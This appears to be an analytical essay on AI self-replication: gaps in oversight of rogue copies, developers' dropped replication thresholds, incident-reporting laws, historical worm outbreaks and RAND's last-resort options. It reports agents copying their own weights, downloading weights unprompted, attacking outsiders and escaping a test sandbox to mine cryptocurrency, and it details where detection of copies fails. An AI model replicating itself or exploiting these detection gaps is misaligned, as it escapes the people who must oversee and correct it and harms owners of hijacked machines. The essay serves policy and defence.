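Identity checks would give the company an earlier chance. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal also covered the use of rented computers to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on which the part about AI training was based.

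Such a rule might have helped, because in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models failed completely at an identity check like those banks use, though newer models may do better. But the proposal did not cover American customers, and an identity check does little to stop a copy that runs on the account of a real person who has stopped paying attention. The proposal's AI provisions were about training, whereas a rogue copy only needs to run a model that somebody has already trained.

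Export controls have a similar limit. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that under 2025 guidance, a company may need a cloud-related licence if it knows that its chips or support will help train AI models for customers from China and certain other countries. The government issued the guidance when it decided to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls on chips and models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that without that rule, no American export control would restrict renting out cloud computing as such. The Commerce Department withdrew another draft rule in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes it as a rule about exporting chips, so it would not have identified cloud customers either.

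An agent that copies only its text files has to send its requests to a model. If it uses an inference provider, a company that hosts and runs models for others, that company handles all the text and could in principle read it. The provider can therefore see much more of what the agent is doing than the firm renting out the server can. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require inference providers, model developers and users to secure the systems they control. That would make those systems harder to break into, but a rogue agent could still pay a secure provider to run a model for it.

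### Open-weight models run in private

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the model's maker receives no logs, has no account to close and cannot recall the file. A download site can count downloads but cannot see what people do with the model, and anyone who has the file can make more copies. Air and colleagues report that in a few of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, though nobody had suggested this to them. Hugging Face could have seen those downloads, but they would have looked like ordinary ones.

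The owner of the machine is then the only one left to oversee the copies. If the owner started them on purpose, the first person with a reason to investigate is the victim of an attack, who may be unable to tell that a language model is behind it.

This gap would be hard to close by monitoring users. Most private use is harmless, and many people run models at home or at work so that no company sees their data. To know what every private copy was doing, a government would have to inspect private computers, which would be very intrusive and probably ineffective. It is more practical to look for rogue copies at the machines they attack and in the data centres where large models have to run.

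### Stolen computing time in ordinary organisations

A university or company whose computers run a stolen copy has reason to object and can switch the machines off. Security teams know the problem because criminals have stolen computing time for years to mine cryptocurrency. The usual signs are a busy processor, slower work for legitimate users, unexplained network traffic and a higher bill.

How much the bill rises depends on who owns the hardware. An A100 GPU draws up to about 400 watts, so running one continuously for a month uses up to about 288 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $43 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An organisation that owns its GPUs would hardly notice that on a building's electricity bill. If the organisation rents GPUs by the hour and the copy starts an extra one, the same month costs between $720 and $1,440, and the charge appears on an itemised invoice. To spot the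 extra GPU, someone still has to read the invoice and know which machines should be on it.

Slow discovery greatly lowers the removal rate d in the growth formula. Suppose monthly bills are the only check, copies start on random days, and each bill has a one in four chance (an invented figure) of leading someone to the copy. The average copy then lasts about 105 days, so d is about 0.01 per day. A copy would have to reproduce only once every three and a half months to keep the population level. If a security team found half of all copies within ten days, d would be about seven times higher.

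The organisation may not be legally required to tell anyone what it found. Laws on reporting data breaches mostly concern personal information, and a copy that used only processor time might not have touched any. An administrator could assume the copy was cryptocurrency-mining software and delete it. Other organisations would then get no warning, and nobody could count the copies.

### Devices at home

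Anthropic's fifteen TV boxes worked together as one very slow machine. A TV box in a home usually has no administrator. If running a piece of a model used an extra five watts, it would add about 54 cents a month to the owner's electricity bill. The owner might notice films stuttering, but would probably blame the box or the internet connection.

Internet providers are better placed to notice an AI running across home devices, because devices that share a model have to exchange data for every token. A provider can see how much traffic a home sends and where it goes, but usually not its contents. Providers already warn some customers about infected devices, but a household may not know which device is infected.

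If a manufacturer still supports a product, it can often repair a flaw in every device at once by sending an update. Makers of very cheap devices may stop sending updates early or never send any. Some governments have begun to require better security. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices in 2024. The European Union's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, starting in September 2026. Most of its other requirements take effect in December 2027. These rules should make new devices harder for any intruder, AI or human, to break into, but they do much less to protect devices that people already own.

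### Replication in the companies' own rules

Models get so little oversight once they leave their developers' control that a lot depends on what developers do beforehand. Developers' safety policies originally featured replication prominently.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation one of the triggers for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards covering security and release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic was committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In October 2024 the company turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run further tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically apply ASL-3. Version 3.0, in February 2026, left replication out of the thresholds. The July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible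 Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions replication only in the changelog.

According to the changelog, Anthropic made the 2024 change because it had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not require ASL-3. It had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite as a whole is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That argument supports making fewer unilateral promises, but it does not explain why replication in particular should be removed from the policy.

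One of the four remaining thresholds concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. It might cover a model that smuggled its own weights out of Anthropic, but it does not cover a copy on a stranger's server, because nobody relies on that copy. Anthropic has dropped its standing commitment to check whether models can replicate themselves and to respond if they can. It has kept the ASL-3 protections in place because of biological and chemical weapons, so the practical loss is smaller than it sounds.

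OpenAI used to track replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. Under its first framework, it could release a model only if the model's risk score in each tracked category was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 revision split the category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked risk and moving replication to a list for further research. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It did not specify which of these criteria replication failed to meet, only that the threat models were not mature enough. Difficulty measuring replication is a weaker reason not to track it now than it was then, since several groups have published tests. Under the framework, the next step is to make replication a tracked category.

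Air and colleagues write that replication therefore no longer affects whether OpenAI releases a model. This is true of the replication category, but OpenAI defines that category to exclude abilities it tracks elsewhere. A model that spreads by hacking would also fall under the cybersecurity category, which can still delay a release. However, the cybersecurity thresholds refer to targets with reasonable defences, and a replicator can spread through machines with almost none.

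OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes experts who thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack might have crossed such a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI has also said that it will revise the framework, which gives it an opportunity to reconsider how it treats replication.

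Google DeepMind did something similar. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, included a critical level at which a model could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this level. A September 2025 revision expanded its coverage of models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct or shut them down, a related but different danger.

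Critics object that companies loosened these rules while the ability was growing. The dates do not support the claim in Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* that the rules were loosened in "near-perfect lockstep" with the rise in Palisade's success rates. Anthropic's first change and OpenAI's change both came before May 2025, when Anthropic released the model that later scored 6%. Palisade published its results in May 2026, after all of these changes.

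The objection holds up better if it claims only that models were improving throughout the period in which companies relaxed their rules. The AI Security Institute's scores for the separate skills rose steeply between early 2023 and summer 2025. Anthropic removed the checkpoint in the same month that it released Opus 4.6, which went on to score 81%. A checkpoint commits a company to look harder before it is sure that there is a danger. It is designed for cases like this one, where a model can copy itself onto a weak server but, as the companies could reasonably argue, is still a long way from being able to cause a catastrophe.

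OpenAI's critics were also divided about its new categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought it was hopeless to defend only against dangers that people can describe in detail, especially for autonomous replication. His objection looks stronger after July 2026, because few people would have described in advance the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

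### Legal duties

GovAI notes that company policies like these became a foundation for laws. The laws have brought back some of the dropped material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives one example for the highest loss-of-control tier that comes close to describing replication: a model that can gain resources and expand "against active countermeasures". But OpenAI does not tie the tier to any particular test of copying.

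Three sets of rules require developers to report incidents, and one international declaration asks them to share alerts.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer |
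| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Safety incidents similar to California's |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | 5 days for a serious security breach; other deadlines run from 2 to 15 days | Includes a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems |
| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November 2026 | None | Serious incidents |

As signed, the California law does not require developers to report an escape or a theft of weights in itself unless somebody dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape that has not yet hurt anyone could therefore go unreported in the weeks when a warning would be most useful.

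The European code is better suited to this scenario because it explicitly covers the escape of a model's weights, even if nobody has been injured. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks.

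All of these duties fall on developers and begin when a developer learns of an incident. If a company noticed that its own model had escaped, the European rules would apply at once and the Californian ones perhaps later. If the runaway copy was an open-weight model, its developer would probably learn of it from news reports. California also lets members of the public report incidents to its emergency services office, so a hosting company or a victim could report the copy, but neither is required to.

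Many open-weight models are also too small to be covered. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 27 billion weights trained on an assumed 40 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold and about a fifteenth of California's. Yet a model of this size copied itself across three borders in Palisade's experiment.

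California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which it describes as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit was filed on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to contain their models, and a similar argument might apply to a company whose model escaped permanently. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and needs a defendant. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the state would have to either persuade a court that publishing the weights was itself negligent or find whoever released the agent. Police could still seize servers under ordinary criminal law, as they have done against botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

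France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines. Alerts could still be useful against an AI copy that nobody operates, because they can pass between companies that each hold part of the evidence. In July, Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked and OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts, but several days passed before anyone connected the two. Hosting companies and internet providers would also need to receive the alerts, since they are the ones that could act on them.

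The US federal government has not settled on a general AI law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI, a Markup* describes a burst of federal activity in June 2026, including a bipartisan draft bill and a proposal by OpenAI to turn state laws such as SB 53 into national ones. Those state laws focus on developers, so national versions would too.

### How much warning the open-weight lag gives

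The rules barely cover models that no company runs, so it matters how soon dangerous abilities reach models that anyone can download. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. The gap in general ability is smaller. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

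With a lag of six to seven months, defenders have roughly half a year after a closed model first shows a hacking ability before anyone can run a model with the same ability without a company monitoring its use. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so if the lag applied to Palisade's test, an open-weight model should have matched Opus 4.6's 81% by about September. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level on 1 September, so with a similar lag, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive in March 2027.

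These dates are rough. Epoch's figure is an average over cybersecurity tests, and the best open-weight models need data-centre hardware, so models for home devices will come later. On the other hand, developers test their strongest models privately before releasing them, and the public's warning period starts only when they disclose the results. If somebody stole a closed model's weights, there would be no lag for that model.

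A lag of half a year gives defenders time to fix many flaws, especially if they can use the closed models to look for them. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window". But it is much too short for ordinary rulemaking. The American proposal on cloud customers' identities was still not in force more than thirteen months after the Commerce Department published it, about twice the lag. Once the lag ends and an open-weight model is released, neither a government nor the developer can take it back.

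## Damage and removal in past worm and botnet outbreaks

Self-spreading software that nobody can call back existed long before AI agents. Past outbreaks provide real figures for harm and removal, which laboratory experiments can't. The table compares three worms and a botnet, none of which used AI.

| Outbreak | Devices | Estimated cost | How long it went unnoticed | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
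| Conficker (2008) | Roughly 10 million at its peak | No reliable total | Weeks for researchers, years for many owners | A coalition cut it off from its operators |
| WannaCry (May 2017) | More than 200,000 | $4 billion to $8 billion | Hours | A researcher triggered a kill switch |
| NotPetya (June 2017) | No reliable worldwide count | More than $10 billion | Minutes, once released | Owners unplugged their networks, or it ran out of machines |
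| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | Between 1 million and more than 10 million | No reliable total | Probably more than a year | Companies cut some devices off from its servers |

### The two worms of 2017

WannaCry encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official review of its effect on England's National Health Service. The worm stopped locking computers on the evening of its first day, largely by luck, after a security researcher studying it registered a web address that its code looked up. The address had not existed until then, and the worm shut down if it got an answer.

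At least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and similar services, reported disruption. The worm had locked devices at 34 of them. Others shut down their own systems, including email, because central advice came too late. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch that would have protected them. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts, none of which passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems.

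Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week. They valued the lost work at £5.9 million. The health department estimated a total cost of £92.5 million, which also covered family doctors and included £73 million for restoring systems and data afterwards.

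Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths in emergency departments during the WannaCry attack. They call this a crude measure of harm, and it would miss patients who died later on a ward. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that the mortality index for 2017 was about 7 points higher at affected hospitals than at others. If 100 on that index is the expected number of deaths, 7 points over a year equals nearly four weeks of expected deaths. One week of disruption is very unlikely to have caused that many, so the affected hospitals probably differed from the others in other ways.

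NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but nobody could decrypt the files, even if the victim paid. Fortune (2018) reports that Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that the attackers had taken over the update servers of a small Ukrainian company that spring. Almost every business in the country used the company's accounting software. Once inside a network, the worm spread through unpatched machines and collected passwords that let it into patched ones.

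NotPetya took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It also hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies and more than 22 banks, and a senior official estimated that it wiped a tenth of Ukraine's computers. The shipping company Maersk had the accounting software that spread NotPetya on a single computer in Odesa, which was enough to disrupt 17 of its 76 port terminals around the world.

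In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley health system lost important clinical systems for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Tom Bossert, formerly the White House's senior cybersecurity official, told WIRED that nobody had died.

NotPetya had no worldwide kill switch. It spread mainly inside networks it had already entered, so it stopped when it ran out of machines there or when staff unplugged the network cables. Maersk took more than two hours to disconnect its global network. Disconnection at that speed is a very high removal rate d in the growth formula, but it did little good because the worm did its damage within seconds of arriving.

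### Infections that lasted for years

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Estimates of its peak size run from several million computers to about 15 million. It disrupted some organisations, including the French navy, which had to ground some of its aircraft. But its operators did little with it beyond sending spam and selling fake antivirus software.

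Infected computers checked for instructions at new web addresses that the worm generated every day. From early 2009, a coalition of technology companies, researchers and internet registries blocked or registered those addresses before the operators could use them to send instructions, but the worm remained on the machines. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million infected computers and found that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

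If the peak was 10 million, the infected population halved about every 22 months, so d exceeded b in the growth formula by only about 0.001 per day. Most owners of infected computers had little reason to act, since their computers still worked.

BadBox 2.0 ran on cheap Android TV boxes and similar devices, like the ones in Anthropic's household experiment. It was a botnet rather than a worm, because it did not spread from box to box. Some boxes came with the malware installed, and others got it from unofficial app stores. The operators used the boxes for advertising fraud and sold other criminals access to the owners' internet connections.

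Researchers exposed an earlier version of the botnet in October 2023. By March 2025, when the security company HUMAN described the new version, it was on more than a million devices in over 200 countries and territories. HUMAN, Google and other partners cut off about half a million of these devices from the servers that controlled them. Google sued the operators that July and put the total at more than 10 million devices, though better counting may explain much of the increase.

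BadBox shows that hostile software can run in millions of homes for a long time without the owners objecting. It is weaker evidence that a language model could do the same, because BadBox's advertising fraud needs far less memory and processing power than a model does.

### How the damage compares with the thresholds

The White House assessed NotPetya's damage at $10 billion, ten times California's threshold of $1 billion, assuming that enough of the loss counts as property damage. NotPetya would pass the threshold even if that figure is too high, because the Justice Department attributes nearly $1 billion in losses to just three victims, and Maersk, which was not one of them, expected to spend up to $300 million. WannaCry's financial losses also pass the lower threshold. Ordinary worms therefore caused catastrophes in the weaker sense twice in two months, and the question for an AI worm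 is whether it could do much worse.

If OpenAI's threshold means at least $200 billion in damage, NotPetya reached about 5% of it. Neither worm is known to have killed anyone, so both also fall short of the number of deaths in either threshold.

WannaCry cost an average of $20,000 to $40,000 per infected computer. At that rate, a worm would have to infect 5 million to 10 million computers, about as many as Conficker did, to cause $200 billion of damage. By this calculation, a worm with Conficker's reach and NotPetya's destructiveness seems capable of causing a catastrophe in the stronger sense.

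The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is a reason to distrust this arithmetic. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them at airlines and hospitals. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, far less than $200 billion. The update destroyed no data, and most organisations recovered within days. The total harm depends heavily on which machines fail and whether their owners can restore them.

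### What an AI worm would change

Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had the same weakness, and each could have protected itself by installing one patch or changing its firewall settings. No single patch would stop an adaptive worm like the Toronto one. Patching already gave less protection against NotPetya, which stole passwords, so AI extends an existing trend.

Guan and colleagues argue that AI worms change the economics of attacks more than the technique. Skilled attackers could tailor an attack to each target but had the resources for only a few targets, while older worms reached many targets without tailoring. An AI worm can tailor its attacks and still reach many targets, and each new infection costs its owner nothing because the victims pay for the computing. This seems right about money, but each infection still takes time on captured hardware, which is scarce.

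A self-prompting agent would also be harder to disarm. Conficker and BadBox relied on outside instructions, so defenders could make them largely harmless by taking over the addresses or servers that the instructions came from. An agent that writes its own instructions doesn't depend on such addresses or servers, so defenders would have to target the machines that run the model.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building kill switches for their systems, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. WannaCry's kill switch worked on strangers' computers because it was part of the worm. A kill switch in an AI company's data centre could not stop a copy running elsewhere.

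Other differences favour the defenders. WannaCry was a few megabytes, while a copy in Palisade's experiments included about 119 gigabytes of weights, tens of thousands of times as much. Sending that over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take about 13 hours. Experts quoted by Live Science thought transfers of this size would look suspicious on a monitored company network. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because of the hardware it needs. His point holds for the largest models but not for those of about 30 billion weights. The Toronto worm also avoided most of the transfers by installing its model only on machines with GPUs.

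Small models also make many mistakes. Guan and colleagues list weaknesses such as retrying an attack that has already failed, forgetting a password the model found, and losing track of which connection leads to which machine. Failed attempts can leave traces. An ordinary worm's author can test its few moves in advance, so the worm tends to leave fewer traces for each machine it enters.

The Toronto worm took days to spread, while NotPetya took seconds, but the extra time helps defenders only if they know about the worm. WannaCry and NotPetya were easy to notice because they displayed a message on every screen they locked. A slow worm that did no visible damage for months would be more like Conficker, and the owners of infected machines might leave it in place for as long as they left Conficker.

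Defenders can use AI too, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm into a tool that finds and repairs flaws. This would help most where someone is responsible for the repairs. WannaCry infected the NHS even though inspections had already shown the NHS that its defences were poor.

An AI worm built with late-2026 models would probably do less damage on its first day than NotPetya did but take longer to eradicate than WannaCry. The first-day estimate is more likely to become outdated as models improve, because it depends on them being slow and unreliable.

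### From costly to catastrophic

An outbreak would probably have to do more than disable office computers to kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It might damage the infrastructure people depend on, contribute to a weapon, or make human attackers much more effective. The kind of public evidence differs for each of these possibilities.

Cyberattacks on infrastructure have happened without AI. The U.S. Department of Justice says two pieces of malware, KillDisk and Industroyer, each caused blackouts in Ukraine, and it has charged Russian military officers over the attacks. The 2015 blackout affected about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In these attacks, a government's hackers chose the targets, and the power came back the same day. NotPetya hit six power companies without causing a known blackout, which suggests that spreading through a company's office network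 is much easier than cutting off the electricity. No AI agent is publicly known to have caused a blackout. To cause a catastrophe this way, a population of rogue copies would have to match a state's specialists and then prevent repairs for weeks.

Deaths might be more likely in hospitals, because harm there could grow faster than the number of infected machines. During WannaCry, neighbouring hospitals took the patients whom infected hospitals turned away. Ghafur and colleagues calculate that if every trust had been infected, emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients that week. Those patients would have had no working hospital nearby, and the researchers say that nobody understands what would happen then. After a 2024 ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death,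 which is far below a toll of 50 or of thousands.

The evidence on weapons concerns what models know and are willing to help with, and none of it involves self-copying. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some of Anthropic's tests. According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, found substantial uncertainty about how much such abilities raise the real risk, because there are practical barriers to making these weapons.

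Copies on stolen servers would face those barriers too. They would have no laboratory and would need to hire, deceive or assist people who have one. But replication removes one protection, a model company's refusals and monitoring. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* describes research at RAND, an American policy institute, which concluded that AI could cause human extinction only with extreme difficulty and that a pandemic was a more plausible means than nuclear war or climate change. Extinction is much more severe than either threshold here, so this finding is only mildly reassuring.

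Helping human attackers is the best documented of these routes. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. Rogue copies could add to this supply by selling access to the machines they had entered, as BadBox's operators did. This would probably mean more of the crime that already exists. The damage could fairly easily reach billions of dollars, but it would reach the higher threshold only if the attacks were far more destructive or happened all at once.

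### RAND's options of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly if prevention failed and dangerous copies were running worldwide. He found that each would do serious damage, might not work, or both.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may weaken it more than most. Nobody can know how well the attack would work without trying it. It could also wreck the power grids that people would need for recovery, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for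 a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but the internet has few central points to switch off. Vermeer considered interfering with the systems that direct traffic and translate website names into numerical addresses. The United States would have to control many organisations at once, some of them abroad, and a capable AI might communicate without those systems. Physically disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables is unrealistic, though disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. Even a successful shutdown would leave every copy in place, and people would have to remove them without using the internet.

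The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One version would spread through the same machines and use up their computing power, while another would hunt for copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, partly because the hunters could run on whole data centres while the rogue copies would have to use whatever hardware they could find. But a hunter independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

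In 2003 the Welchia worm, a program much simpler than an AI system, tried to delete another worm, Blaster, and install the patch that blocked it. Welchia generated so much traffic that it slowed down many networks.

Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus mostly on prevention. His conclusions apply less to weaker systems, because he assumed an AI that threatens humanity or the US government and can survive without human maintenance. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre. Those measures would matter most against copies of limited ability, and they closely resemble what worked in 2017. His findings are therefore a poor guide to whether people could contain a rogue population while it was still small.

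People would also need to recognise what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* crisis exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. According to RAND, they learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, with no known motive. Identifying the attacker proved crucial to the international response. The exercise took such an outbreak as its premise, so it is not evidence of how likely one is. But it suggests that governments might suspect each other during the first days, when the copies would be fewest and easiest to remove.

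### Criminals or the AI itself

Watkins, one of the experts who told Live Science that criminals worried them more than rogue AI, considered self-replication less urgent than ransomware and stolen passwords. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI projects at HIM Business School, called Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached". Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, also thinks the threat is less novel than it seems.

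Others worry more about the AI. Axios reports that several Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that rogue AI could destroy humanity. The International AI Safety Report falls between these positions. According to ASIS, it treats loss of control, in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, as a hypothesised risk. The report judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

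The criminal explanation is better supported so far. People released all three worms in the table and ran BadBox, and criminals have an obvious motive to use an AI worm.

But the report came out in February and Live Science's article in May, before the July break-ins showed that agents would attack outsiders without a criminal directing them. An earlier sign was a December 2025 study, mentioned by Live Science, in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. None of these cases involved a model copying its own weights, so they make the AI explanation more plausible but don't make it the more likely one.

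The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread back into Russia and hit the state oil company, Rosneft. Conficker stayed on nearly a million computers after its operators abandoned it. Both outbreaks escaped their creators' control, as an AI worm might. But unlike an abandoned copy of Conficker, which could only wait for orders, an AI agent could go on choosing targets after its operators had left.
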